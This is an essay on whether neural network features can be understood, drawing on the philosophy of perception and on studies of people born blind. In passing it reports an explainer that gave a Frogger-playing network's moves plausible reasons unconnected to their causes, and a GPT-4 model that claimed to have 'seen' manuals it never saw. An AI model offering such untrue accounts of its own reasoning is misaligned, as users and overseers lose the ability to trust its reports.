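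In some patients, the two brain hemispheres no longer communicate. If researchers show the instruction to get up and walk only to the right hemisphere, the patient gets up. The left hemisphere, which does most of the talking, has not received the instruction, but the patient may still say he wanted to get a Coke from the kitchen. Healthy people do something similar in experiments on choice blindness. They choose between two things, the experimenter secretly hands them the one they rejected, and most then explain why they chose the one they were handed.

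People also prefer such explanations from machines. Buckner describes a program that gave human-sounding reasons for a neural network's moves in the video game Frogger. Its developers admitted that the reasons had no direct link to what caused the moves, but users still liked them better than the network's own confidence values, which were more accurate.

Buckner makes a similar point about feature visualization. The images this technique synthesizes for a network's units often look like strange mixtures of animals and objects, but the images were just as strange when researchers used it on neurons in a living monkey. People take the strangeness of a network's images as a sign that networks perceive the world in an alien way. Buckner concludes instead that networks have no fundamental interpretability problem that human minds don't share.

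The evidence supports part of this argument. Introspection is the wrong standard for understanding a feature, because people can't understand most of their own features that way. A network that produces no explanation of its features, or whose features look odd when synthesized, is no worse in this respect than a person. The Frogger example also suggests that people can't reliably tell whether an explanation is true by how satisfying it is. It makes more sense to judge an account of a human or machine feature by whether it predicts what happens when the input changes.

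A person's inability to report her own features doesn't show that machine features are no harder to understand than human ones, because it has little bearing on how hard her features are for somebody else to discover. Two languages may both be unreadable to a beginner even though one takes ten times as long to learn. Buckner compares what people and networks can reveal about themselves, and he accepts that there may be good reasons to demand more of networks than of people.

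Someone who wants to know whether a friend will recognize a blurred face can look at the picture herself, because her friend's visual system is much like her own. She doesn't need to know which features either of them uses. Looking at the picture works much less well for predicting how a network will respond. In the last of Dujmović and colleagues' experiments, which used similar-looking alternatives, two networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a person and a network did so about 10% of the time. People agreed with each other more than they agreed with the networks.

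In other ways, machines are easier to study. A researcher can read every activation, run the same image a million times, or switch off a single unit to see what changes, none of which is possible with a living person. Some machines can also answer questions about themselves, although an image classifier that outputs only class labels can't. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports that language models can describe some of the processes behind their decisions, and presents questioning them as a third way to study them, alongside behavioural experiments and examining their internals.

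Whether machine features are harder to understand than human ones has to be measured. Researchers could give people equal practice at predicting other people's judgments and a network's judgments of the same images, then test their predictions on new images. Repeating the test with written descriptions of the features instead of practice would show how much of any advantage in predicting other people comes from having similar eyes and brains.

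## Whether knowing all the facts about a perception is enough

Even if researchers learned everything about how a person's visual system, or a network, responds to images, there might still be something they didn't know. Ines, who operates the infrared box, is in a similar position on a small scale. After the technician's explanation, she can describe the box's feature correctly, but she has never experienced infrared as a creature that senses it does. Philosophers have long argued about whether someone like her lacks any knowledge, usually using colour as the example.

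### Acquaintance and description

Bertrand Russell set out the standard terms in *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a 1912 book chapter. A person has knowledge by acquaintance of anything she is directly aware of, without inferring it or relying on truths about it. If she looks at a brown table, she is acquainted with the particular shade she sees. She may later learn that the shade is dark, but Russell holds that such truths don't improve her knowledge of the colour itself, which was complete when she saw it. She knows the table only by description, as the physical object that causes these appearances.

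Description matters to Russell because it lets people know about things they haven't experienced. He thinks a person can understand a proposition only if she is acquainted with all its parts, which include general ideas, such as whiteness, as well as individual appearances. But she can combine those parts to describe things she will never meet. People who never met Bismarck, for example, can know him as the first Chancellor of the German Empire. By this standard, Ines knows the box's feature by description, because she is acquainted with warmth, outlines and contrast.

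Russell's claim that seeing a colour gives complete knowledge of it seems to conflict with the evidence that people are often wrong about their own experience, for instance about how much of a scene they see sharply. Russell could reply that these people lack knowledge of truths about their experience, which is different from acquaintance with it. But if a person can be perfectly acquainted with an experience while everything she believes about it is false, it is unclear what she knows.

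### The missing shade of blue

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked whether people can even think of a quality they have never experienced. *Of the Origin of our Ideas* separates complex ideas from simple ones. A person can imagine a city with golden pavements and ruby walls by combining familiar parts. A simple idea, such as that of scarlet, has no parts to combine, so Hume argues that it must first come from an experience that it resembles. He writes that nobody can form a correct idea of the taste of a pineapple without having tasted one.

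Hume then gives a counterexample to his own rule. A man has seen every colour except one shade of blue. Someone lays out all the other blues from deepest to lightest, and the man notices a larger step where the missing shade belongs. Hume asks whether the man could imagine that shade, and expects nearly everyone to agree that he could. Hume admits that this breaks the rule, but considers the case too unusual to justify changing it.

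This seems hasty, because the same thing could happen with any other shade, or with a musical note between two familiar ones. *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue, Interpreted as Involving Habitual Spectra* argues that the case may show that Hume's empiricism rests on a mistake, which he denied. A smaller change to his view would be to say that forming a simple idea requires experience of similar things, though not necessarily of the thing itself. The man knows the blues on both sides of the gap and how they change from one to the next, whereas someone who has never tasted fruit has nothing comparable to help her imagine the taste of pineapple.

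If similar experiences help, then knowing what an experience is like may be a matter of degree. *Knowing what it's like* (2023) defends this view with the example of the philosopher David Lewis, who never tasted Vegemite, a salty yeast spread. The article argues that such knowledge can be more or less exact, so Lewis had some knowledge of what Vegemite tastes like, although most people say he had none. On this view, a person who had eaten other yeast spreads would presumably know more about the taste than one who had eaten only fruit.

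It would be hard to confirm that Hume's man had imagined the missing shade. An experimenter could ask him to pick it from several similar ones, but he might choose correctly by comparing each with the shades on either side of the gap, without having imagined it beforehand.

### Fred and Mary

The best-known modern argument on this question is an attack on physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical. The philosopher Frank Jackson (1982) begins the argument in *The Qualia Problem* by imagining Fred, a man who sees a colour that nobody else can. Fred sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups, and if someone shuffles them while he is blindfolded, he sorts them the same way again once the blindfold is off. He says that he sees two colours, as different as yellow and blue, where others see only red. His visual system turns out to separate two groups of wavelengths that affect other people's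 eyes alike.

Jackson argues that we could know every physical fact about Fred and still not know what the extra colour looks like to him. If surgeons could give others the same kind of vision, people would expect to find out at last. Jackson says Fred and his extra colour are rhetorical devices, and he uses the story of Mary to make the same point about an ordinary person and familiar colours. Thomas Nagel had made a related point in a 1974 essay about bats.

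Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She studies the world through a black-and-white television and learns all the physical facts about what happens when people see colours. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson's argument, known as the knowledge argument, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows all the physical facts about colour vision.
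2. When she first sees red, she learns something.
3. What she learns is a fact, and one she did not know before.
4. So some facts about colour vision are not physical, and physicalism is false.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, because someone who knows all the physical facts can only learn facts of another kind. The argument requires Mary to learn a new fact, not just have a new experience, which no physicalist would deny she has. Jackson (1986) emphasizes in *What Mary Didn't Know* that she also learns what other people had been experiencing all along.

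Some objections concern only the details of the story. Evan Thompson pointed out that Mary might see colours in dreams or by rubbing her eyes. But one can change the story so that she is born unable to experience colour and gains the ability through an operation. The more serious objections each target one of the premises.

### Whether Mary knows all the physical facts

A physicalist can say that what it is like to see red is a physical fact that people can learn only by seeing red. Owen Flanagan separates the claim that everything is physical from the claim that the basic sciences can express everything physical in their own terms. If the first claim is true and the second is false, Mary can sit through every science lecture and still lack some physical facts.

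Martine Nida-Rümelin replies that it is hard to understand what makes a fact physical if physical terms can't express it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* describes another reply, David Chalmers's suggestion to count only the facts of microphysics, or of a few specified sciences, as physical. Mary could presumably learn those in the room. The question would then be whether these facts guarantee all others, including facts about experience, as physicalism requires.

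Today's physics is also incomplete, and nobody knows what concepts a finished physics would use, so nobody can be sure that black-and-white lectures could teach it. This uncertainty weakens Jackson's premise, but physicalists still have to explain how Mary could learn what red looks like from a better physics.

### Whether she learns anything

Daniel Dennett denies that Mary would learn anything. Suppose someone tries to trick her by greeting her with a blue banana. Mary knows exactly how a brain responds to each colour. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, she could use a brain scanner to notice that her brain was doing what other people's brains do when they see blue, and so avoid the trap. Most people imagine that she would be fooled into thinking yellow looks like that. Dennett thinks we expect her to learn something because we underestimate what it would mean to know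 *all* the physical facts.

The best answer is that Mary works out the colour only after she has seen the banana. This shows that she can identify the colour she is seeing, not that she knew what it would look like. A person who had only read about two strangers might identify one of them from a scar, but this doesn't mean she could have pictured his face beforehand.

Dennett could reply that Mary doesn't need a scanner, because she would already know in detail how blue would affect her, including what she would feel inclined to say and do. That makes the disagreement harder to resolve, since nobody can really imagine having so much knowledge. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Knowledge Argument* answers that we can judge whether Mary's facts could leave something out by knowing what *sort* of facts they are, without imagining each one.

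Dennett is right that an intuition about someone as extraordinary as Mary is weak evidence. But his position is unusual even among physicalists, most of whom accept that she learns something and question whether it is a new fact.

### Whether she gains an ability

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis proposed that Mary gains abilities. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, argues that someone who tastes Vegemite for the first time becomes able to recognize the taste, imagine it, and predict her behaviour by imagining it, such as whether she would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), he lists the abilities as remembering, imagining and recognizing. Lessons don't give people these abilities, just as reading about bicycles doesn't teach anyone to ride. If abilities are all that Mary gains, her case doesn't threaten physicalism,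 because nobody expects a complete list of facts to provide every skill.

Lewis illustrates the point with an imaginary machine that has two parts. One stores facts, reasons with them, and answers questions. The other makes a template of each pattern it encounters and uses it to recognize that pattern later. The machine may be unable to make a template from stored facts alone. In that case, it could have a full description of a pattern it has never encountered and still lack the ability to recognize the pattern with a template. When it encounters the pattern, it makes the template and gains that ability, but it gains no information. Lewis suggests that people may be rather like this machine.

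Schwarz points out in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not* that Lewis uses "information" in a special sense, which readers often miss. In Lewis's 1983 text, a person gains information when she can rule out a possibility that was open before. For example, learning that a train leaves from platform 4 rules out the other platforms. On Lewis's account, seeing red rules out nothing for Mary, because she already knew which possibility was actual.

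One objection is that people can reason with what they learn from an experience. Brian Loar noted that Mary can now think, "if seeing red is like this, then it is not like that". The parts of an "if" sentence are normally facts, not skills. Lewis could say that "this" refers to a brain state Mary already knew about, but then he must explain why the sentence seems new to her. His answer would start to resemble the view that she encounters an old fact in a new way.

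Earl Conee argued that a person can have either the abilities or the knowledge without the other. He imagined a woman, Martha, who is very good at visualizing shades between those she has seen, but who has never seen or tried to picture cherry red. She has the ability to imagine it, but it seems wrong to say that she already knows what it is like to see it. Hume's man is in the same position before he starts to imagine the missing shade. Someone who can't form mental images may still know what red is like while she is looking at it.

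In *Imagining, Recognizing and Discriminating*, Nanay tries to defend the ability view by changing which ability it requires. He proposes that knowing what an experience is like means being able to distinguish having or imagining it from having or imagining any other experience. This helps with the person who can't form images, because she can still tell that seeing red differs from seeing green. It is less clear that it helps with Martha, who could presumably tell the shades apart as soon as she pictured them. The ability view explains much of what changes for Mary, but these cases suggest that it doesn't explain everything.

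### Whether she gains acquaintance

Conee himself returns to Russell's distinction and proposes that Mary gains acquaintance with the experience of red, rather than a fact or an ability. A person can learn many facts about Sydney but isn't acquainted with the city until she goes there. Since having an experience is the most direct way of being aware of it, Mary can't become acquainted with red until she sees it.

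Paul Churchland argued that if Jackson's reasoning worked against physicalism, it would work equally well against dualism, the view that some aspects of the mind are not physical. Mary could attend lectures on every non-physical fact about colour and still lack acquaintance with red. *Knowledge Argument* reports that Jackson denied the cases are parallel. He thought lectures could plausibly cover everything physical, but that a dualist has no reason to accept that they could cover everything non-physical.

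A more basic problem with the acquaintance view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that "acquaintance" is ambiguous. If it means only having the experience, the view is true but trivial, because everyone agrees that Mary has a new experience. If it means a kind of knowledge, the view's defenders must show that this knowledge includes no fact. Brie Gertler adds that Conee doesn't explain why Mary needs the experience, when a person can come to know a city by learning about it. A dualist can answer that the experience has a special non-physical quality.

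A defender of acquaintance can fairly reply that Jackson must show that Mary's new knowledge includes a fact, because he is trying to refute physicalism. This reply blocks his refutation but doesn't explain what acquaintance gives Mary.

### Whether the fact is an old one

Other physicalists accept that Mary's new knowledge is of a fact, but say she already knew that fact under another description. Someone who knows that Bruce Wayne is six feet two doesn't learn a new fact about anyone's height by hearing that Batman is six feet two. Mary knew in her room that people who look at ripe tomatoes are in a certain brain state. After seeing red, she can think of the same state in a new way, as the experience of seeing *this*. Philosophers call the concept she uses a phenomenal concept, because people normally get it by having the experience.

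A natural objection is that someone who already knew Bruce Wayne's height does learn something when she hears Batman's, such as that the man in the cape is as tall as the millionaire. A new way of thinking about a thing usually brings new facts that connect it to the old way. Chalmers raises a similar worry about Mary. Her new concept has to explain why she gains knowledge, and a concept rich enough to do that may refer to something non-physical. Loar and others try to avoid this by holding that the concept refers to the brain state directly, not through any further property.

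A physicalist may explain why Mary couldn't work out the fact in advance by comparing it with the fact that water is H₂O, which nobody could discover by reasoning from the word "water". In 1995, Jackson answered that the comparison helps his argument. One can't infer that water covers most of the planet just from knowing that H₂O does, but one can after learning that H₂O is the clear, almost tasteless substance in the lakes and seas. If physicalism is true, Mary has the whole physical story, so she should be able to make the corresponding inference about red.

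Defenders of phenomenal concepts reply that Mary can't draw a conclusion using concepts she doesn't yet have. This seems to be their strongest answer, but it depends on Mary being unable to acquire the concept in her room. Derek Ball disputes this, arguing that she can possess such concepts even without belonging to a linguistic community (reported in Nida-Rümelin and O Conaill, 2019, *Notes to Qualia*). If he is right, a lack of concepts can't explain what changes when she sees red.

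### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson later rejected his own conclusion. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he argues that seeing red leaves a trace in Mary's memory, that her knowledge of what red is like depends on this trace, and that the entire process has physical causes. He proposes that people shouldn't hold opinions that go beyond what the best explanation of those opinions requires. Since the best explanation of Mary's new opinion involves only physical events, it gives her no reason to believe in anything non-physical. He adds that a person with a false memory trace could know what red is like without having seen it.

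In 1982, Jackson thought he could answer this kind of objection. A report in one newspaper can be good evidence that another paper contains a similar report, even though neither caused the other. Non-physical qualities of experience might likewise accompany what people say about them without causing it. He now replies that readers can infer the second report only because they know both papers covered the same event, and they know this through the effects newspapers have had on them. Qualities with no physical effects provide no such evidence.

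Someone who believes that experiences are non-physical but affect the brain would reject this argument at the start, and Jackson's only reply is that this kind of dualism is false. His argument is more damaging to his earlier view that experiences have no physical effects. If that view were true, Mary would leave the room and say "so this is red!" whether or not there was any non-physical fact for her to learn.

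Jackson also tries to explain why the story of Mary is so persuasive. Learning how things relate to each other usually takes work. A visitor to Chicago has to compare many records to learn whether the weather is typical for the season, and it takes longer to see that an object is the second largest in a room than to see that it is round. Jackson thinks sensory experience is an exception because it quickly gives us complicated information about relations and functions. We get this information so easily that it seems to be about a simple quality of the experience itself. Physical science includes no such quality, so people conclude that Mary has learned about something non-physical.

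This explanation depends on representationalism, the theory that to have an experience is to represent things as being a certain way. By 2003, Jackson agreed with Nemirow and Lewis about what happens to Mary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether his theory requires him to agree with them, since he could have said that her progress is an illusion. It also mentions that Torin Alter thinks a version of the original argument may survive even if representationalism is true. Jackson's account of how the intuition could mislead is plausible, but it will persuade mainly those who already accept his theory of experience. Chalmers, Alter and others still defend the knowledge argument.

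### What Mary's case means for machine features

None of these philosophers was writing about the features of image classifiers, so applying their arguments to them goes beyond what the philosophers claim. Doing so requires distinguishing what a feature detects, how it detects it, and what it would be like for a person to perceive the same pattern. A lecture could teach Ines what her box's feature detects and how, but according to everyone in the debate except Dennett and those who agree with him, she would still be missing something about what it is like to sense infrared.

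Mary's case concerns only what perception is like. Jackson's argument requires that she already know which light the cells in people's eyes respond to and how the brain processes their signals. If she didn't, what she learned on leaving the room might be an ordinary physical fact, and the argument wouldn't count against physicalism. The argument therefore can't show that people can't understand what a feature detects or how it does so, because it rests on the premise that a person can know both about colour vision.

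Suppose a factory replaces Fred with a camera and a network that sort the tomatoes into the same two groups. An engineer knows every weight in the network and can predict every decision by measuring the light from each tomato. She doesn't know what the extra colour looked like to Fred, but that was a fact about Fred, if it was a fact at all. Unless the network has experiences of its own, she isn't missing a similar fact about the network. If it does have experiences, there is a further question about what they are like, but her account of how it sorts tomatoes is still correct.

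Machines fit Mary's story better than people do in one respect, because a researcher with access to a network can read every weight and activation, whereas nobody knows all the physical facts about a human brain. But the researcher can have all these numbers without knowing what follows from them. When networks predicted patients' race from X-rays, researchers could inspect the networks completely and still not say which pattern was responsible. Further measurements might reveal what the networks detected, but an experience wouldn't, so this isn't an example of Mary's problem.

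On the ability view, one of the abilities Mary gains is recognition, so her case also matters for perceiving the pattern. If she is shown two plain cards of equal brightness on her first day outside, one red and one green, she can see that they differ. But she can't tell which is red without an instrument or some clever reasoning about her own reactions. Once someone tells her, she can recognize red things by looking. Lewis's machine is in the same situation when it has a description but no template. If people work like this, someone given a true description of a feature may also need to see examples before she can spot it in an image.

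Recognizing a pattern and recognizing an experience are different abilities. With the implant that produces no sensation, Ines could say where the warm patches are, but she would have no experience of them to remember or imagine. Some critics have used blindsight to argue against the ability view, since a patient may recognize shapes without knowing what it is like to see them. A defender can answer that the relevant ability is recognizing the *experience* of seeing a shape, and that the patient may lack this ability. So even if Lewis is right, a person who passes every test of recognizing a machine's feature may not have gained everything that Mary gains.

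A description is sometimes enough to teach people to recognise something. The novices who learned to sex chicks from photographs improved greatly after brief instructions on where to look and how to judge whether the structure bulged. They had seen bulges and hollows before, so they only had to combine familiar ideas, as Hume's reader does when imagining a city of gold and rubies. People should be able to learn many features of image classifiers the same way, because these features consist of edges, colours and textures that people already see. Mary's difficulty arises when a pattern involves a quality unlike anything the person has experienced.

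A description made of familiar parts may still be too complicated to use. A complete account of a feature could list hundreds of weights at each of many layers, and nobody could do the calculation in her head while looking at a photograph. Lewis remarks that his machine might be said to lack information "in usable form", and this also fits a person who has all the facts she needs to recognize the pattern but can't apply them quickly enough. A computer could help her apply them, whereas more calculation wouldn't obviously help Mary to know what red looks like.

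Mary could discover the pattern a network detects even when the feature seems to depend on human experience. Suppose a network learns from people's ratings which photographs look "warm" or "gloomy". It receives only pixels and ratings, so whatever it learns is some pattern in the pixels that goes with those ratings. Mary could find that pattern in her room, though she has never seen a warm colour. She might not know what people mean when they say that a photograph looks warm, but predicting their ratings doesn't require that knowledge.

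## Understanding a sense one does not have

Mary has the same kind of eyes and brain as the people she studies, so she can learn what red looks like by leaving her room. A sense that no human has is harder to understand, because people have to rely on descriptions, analogies and instruments. Philosophers disagree about how much these can teach. People born blind are in much the same position with colour, so experiments with them provide evidence on some of the disagreement.

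### The bat's point of view

Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, counts a creature as conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature itself. He assumes that bats are conscious because they are mammals. Many bats find their way by sonar, calling and listening for echoes that give them the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of nearby things. People get similar information from sight, but sonar doesn't work like any human sense, so they have no obvious experience of their own to start from when imagining it. Nagel argues that a person who imagines hanging upside down in an attic all day and catching moths in her mouth at night learns only what it would be like for *her* to behave like a bat.

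A point of view, in Nagel's sense, belongs to a kind of creature rather than to an individual, so he is not claiming that experience is private. One person can often say what another's experience is like because the two are similar enough for one to take up the other's point of view. The less alike two creatures are, the harder it is for either to do this.

An objective description is one that creatures with very different senses could share. A Martian without eyes could learn that lightning is an electrical discharge. This description leaves out how lightning looks to people, but it loses nothing about the lightning itself. Nagel argues that experience is different, because what needs explaining is how the experience seems to the creature that has it, and an objective description leaves out that creature's point of view. Even a complete objective account of a bat's brain would therefore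 omit what the bat's experience is like for the bat.

Nagel concludes only that nobody yet understands how physicalism could be true. This is more cautious than Jackson's conclusion from the Mary thought experiment, that physicalism is false.

### What neuroscience can say about sonar

Objective methods can still reveal a great deal about what sonar delivers. A bat can measure distance by the time an echo takes to return:

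distance = speed of sound × delay / 2

Sound travels at 343 metres per second, so an echo delay of ten milliseconds means the moth is about 1.7 metres away. Some bats also use the change in pitch that motion causes. If such a bat flies towards a wall at 5 metres per second and calls at 61 kHz, roughly three times the highest pitch people can hear, the echo returns at about 62.8 kHz. The bat lowers its call to about 59.2 kHz so that the echo returns at 61 kHz, where its hearing is sharpest. An insect's beating wings produce a flutter that the bat can pick out against this steady tone.

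Akins (1993), in *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?*, uses neuroscientific findings about bats to argue against Nagel. She argues that such research brings people closer to an animal's experience rather than further from it, and might even show that bats have no point of view. On her account, simple control loops may govern a bat's behaviour without the bat representing the world to itself, in which case an objective description would miss nothing.

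*Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness* disputes this reading, arguing that the same findings show that bats are not automatons driven by short loops from input to output. But Akins's first point doesn't depend on her second. Even if bats are conscious, knowing that a bat hears best at one pitch and adjusts its calls to keep their echoes at that pitch tells us something about which differences could matter in its experience.

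At the end of "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", Nagel proposes an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences that creatures unable to have them could understand. He suggests starting with people, by developing concepts that would explain to someone blind from birth what seeing is like. He expects the explanation to be incomplete, but thinks it could go much further than anyone has yet taken it. He finds loose comparisons between the senses, such as the idea that red is like the sound of a trumpet, of little use, and is more hopeful about describing the structure of perception. He also notes that some blind people detect objects by the echoes of clicks or cane taps, and that knowing what this is like might help someone roughly imagine a bat's sonar.

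In a later reply to a critic, Nagel complains that she misrepresented him as saying people can know nothing about what it is like to be a bat. He describes later discoveries about the experiences of bats and other animals as exactly the kind of result he had in mind. So there is little disagreement about how much science can find out. The dispute is about whether anything about a bat's experience would still be unknown after science had found out all it could, and measuring echoes or nerve cells could not settle that alone.

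### When the argument would apply to a machine

Nagel's argument assumes that bats have experiences, so it applies to a machine only if the machine has experiences too. A machine without them, like the network that replaced Fred, has no point of view for a description to leave out.

The argument would also require the particular feature to contribute to the machine's experience. A person's pupils adjust to the brightness of a room, but she doesn't experience the adjustment. A conscious machine might likewise have many features that contribute nothing to its experience.

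Behaviour alone wouldn't establish that a machine has experiences because, as Nagel points out, one could describe a robot by the functions of its inner states even if it experienced nothing. Whether any machine has experiences is an open question.

### What people born blind know about animals

Nagel suggested explaining sight to blind people, and something like this already happens when they grow up among sighted people who talk about what they see. John Locke thought such talk couldn't make a blind person understand colour. A blind man who learned that marigolds are yellow might use the word correctly but believe it referred to their texture. But Landau and Gleitman found that Kelli, a four-year-old girl born blind, knew that colour is a property of physical things and that only the eyes can detect it. Blind adults also know that red is similar to orange and unlike blue or green.

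Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared what 20 adults blind from birth knew about how animals look with what sighted adults knew, 20 of them tested in person and 35 online. In the main task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each of the 435 possible pairs of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put both in the same pile. They then correlated the blind group's figures with the sighted group's.

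They also measured how easy each property is to put into words, from the labels that sighted participants gave their piles. The measure is the probability that two labels picked at random for the same animal match:

D = Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here *N* is the total number of labels, *n* is how many times each different label occurs, and Σ means adding up over the different labels. If eight people out of ten say "grey" and two say "brown", *D* is (56 + 2) / 90, or 0.64. If all ten give different answers, *D* is 0.

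| Property | Ease of wording (*D*) | Blind group with sighted group | Sighted person with sighted group | Blind person with sighted group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

Blind participants agreed with sighted participants least about colour. Sighted participants consistently made piles of white, pink, black and grey animals, but the blind group's sorting showed no such piles. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, the two groups should have agreed most about colour, which is by far the easiest of the three aspects of appearance to describe.

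Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds can work out without being told that they have feathers and wings. She can't work out an animal's colour in the same way, because animals of different kinds, such as polar bears, swans and sheep, are all white.

The mistakes fit this explanation. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, most sighted people picked the parrot, while most blind people picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. The inference was sometimes right. More than half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, which they do, whereas three quarters of the sighted participants said that sharks have skin. The scales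 are too fine to see easily. Inferring an animal's appearance from its kind is like predicting a feature's responses from something correlated with them.

The argument against learning from descriptions is incomplete, however, because blind people may rarely hear animals' colours described. Colours are easy to describe, but sighted people have little reason to tell each other that elephants are grey. Kim and colleagues said they knew of no evidence that people talk less about animals' colours than about their shapes. In a reply that drew on analyses of large collections of text, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued that sighted people's language does little to help blind people learn the typical colours of animals.

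Another explanation comes from Locke, who thought that a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description, but not its colour, because she has felt shapes but has never experienced colours. The experiment can't rule this out, but Locke's explanation can't account for why blind people learn other facts about colour so well.

### What people born blind know about colour

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues tested a more general kind of knowledge in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). They asked 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that two things of the same kind, chosen at random, would have the same colour. Some were natural things, such as lemons. Others were artefacts, including some whose colour matters for their use, such as stop signs, and some whose colour doesn't, such as cars.

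Blind people agreed with each other much less than sighted people did when naming an object's usual colour. But both groups judged that two lemons or two stop signs are likely to be the same colour, and that two cars are not. The blind group rated natural things as slightly less consistent in colour than the sighted group did. This difference disappeared when the researchers asked about invented objects, which neither group had seen.

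Blind people can know what colours are for, and which things tend to have a consistent colour, while being unsure which colour a thing has. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence of this. Blind and sighted participants guessed how many colours each of 60 objects would have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Blind people's guesses correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. In both groups, the guesses closely followed how useful it would be for the object to be colourful.

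The researchers also asked a version of the language model GPT-4 that had learned only from text. Its guesses correlated with people's at about 0.5. When asked to explain its answer for the manual, it referred to most of the manuals "I've seen". It had seen none, so the explanation could not be a true account of how it reached its answer.

Words can convey some associations that seem to belong to experience. Sighted people tend to judge red to be heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found the same tendency, though weaker, in people blind from an early age. Blind and sighted people may also use different brain processes to make the same judgement. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes an experiment that scanned people's brains while they judged how similar colours are. Brain activity reflected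 the similarities in the visual cortex in sighted people, but in regions associated with language in blind people.

These results are encouraging for efforts to understand a machine's features from descriptions. A person can learn how the values of an unfamiliar property are arranged, what the property depends on, and when it is likely to stay the same. Blind participants often lacked detail about individual cases, however. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Blind and sighted participants expressed concepts in silent gestures and listed the concepts' properties. The two groups shared much of their knowledge but differed in the details, most of all for animals.

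Blind people learn about colour over a lifetime of talking with people who can see, in a language with many words for it. People who study a machine perception system don't have this advantage, because nobody grows up talking to beings that perceive its features.

### Molyneux's question

In 1688, the Irish natural philosopher William Molyneux asked Locke whether a person born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell them apart by sight alone when first able to see. Locke thought the person could not.

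Held, Ostrovsky and colleagues tested this in *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt* (2011) with five young people in India who had been blind from birth and had just gained sight through surgery. The objects were 20 pairs of solid shapes, shown on a plain white background and large enough that the patients' still poor eyesight shouldn't matter. In each trial, a patient examined one object and then said which of the two in the pair it was. Within two days of surgery, the patients were nearly always right if they felt the object both times or saw it both times. When they felt it first and then tried to pick it out by sight, they did little better than guessing.

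However, the patients acquired the skill within days, according to Medical Xpress (2011), and Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See* gives a later success rate of about 80%. The neuroscientist Alvaro Pascual-Leone, whom Discover quotes, thought this was too quick for much rewiring in the brain, so the patients couldn't have been starting from zero. The experiment suggests that knowing a shape by touch doesn't let a person recognize it by sight at once, but probably helps her learn to.

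The main objection is that the patients may not yet have seen the shapes properly. They could match an object they had seen with the same object seen again just by comparing two flat patterns of light and dark, but to match it with something they had felt, they needed to see it as a solid thing that would keep its shape from another angle. If they couldn't do that after two days, they would have failed even if the brain has an inborn link between seen and felt shape. Some philosophers have suggested letting patients move around the objects, but this helps only if newly sighted people can use the depth cues that movement provides, which is also in doubt. Flat shapes, such as a raised outline that a patient could both trace and see, would avoid the difficulty.

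Success would have been hard to interpret too. Leibniz noticed that Molyneux's man might reason his way to the answer, because a sphere looks the same however it is turned, while a cube doesn't. A patient in the experiment could likewise have reasoned that an object with many edges ought to look busy, and chosen correctly without perceiving that the two shapes were the same. Any test of whether someone perceives a machine's feature has this problem, since a correct choice can come from perception or from inference. Giving people little time to think only partly solves it.

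*Newly sighted perceivers and the relation between sight and touch* (2024) explains that philosophers have also used Molyneux's question to ask whether a person could rationally doubt that the shape she sees is the shape she feels. Matching scores don't measure this, because someone might overlook the connection for two days and then find it impossible to doubt.

### Observing with instruments

Surgery can't give people infrared vision or sonar, so they have to use instruments. Philosophers disagree about whether people observe what the instruments detect or only infer it.

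In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen counts something as observable if a person would perceive it with her unaided senses under suitable circumstances. Jupiter's moons are observable, even though people on Earth need a telescope to see them, because an astronaut could fly there and look. A charged particle is unobservable because a person could not see it from any position. It leaves a visible track of droplets in a cloud chamber, much as a jet leaves a trail in the sky, but a person could see the jet itself from closer up. Van Fraassen holds that accepting a scientific theory requires believing only what it implies about observable things. A person can use the rest of the theory without believing that it is true.

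The line between what is observable and what is not depends on human bodies, as van Fraassen admits. He regards a person as a measuring device with particular limits, which biology and physics can determine. A common objection, which Grover Maxwell had raised in 1962, is that no sharp break separates looking through a window, through spectacles and through a powerful microscope. Van Fraassen answers that a distinction without a sharp boundary can still be useful, as long as there are clear cases on both sides.

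Ian Hacking based his reply, the 1981 essay *Do We See Through a Microscope?*, on how people use microscopes. He argued that they learn to see with a microscope by doing things as well as by looking, such as injecting fluid into a cell and watching the cell change. He also described small dark bodies that an electron microscope shows in blood platelets. A fluorescence microscope, which depends on different physical processes, shows bodies in the same arrangement. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if two unrelated processes produced the same false pattern, so the electron microscope probably did not create the bodies.

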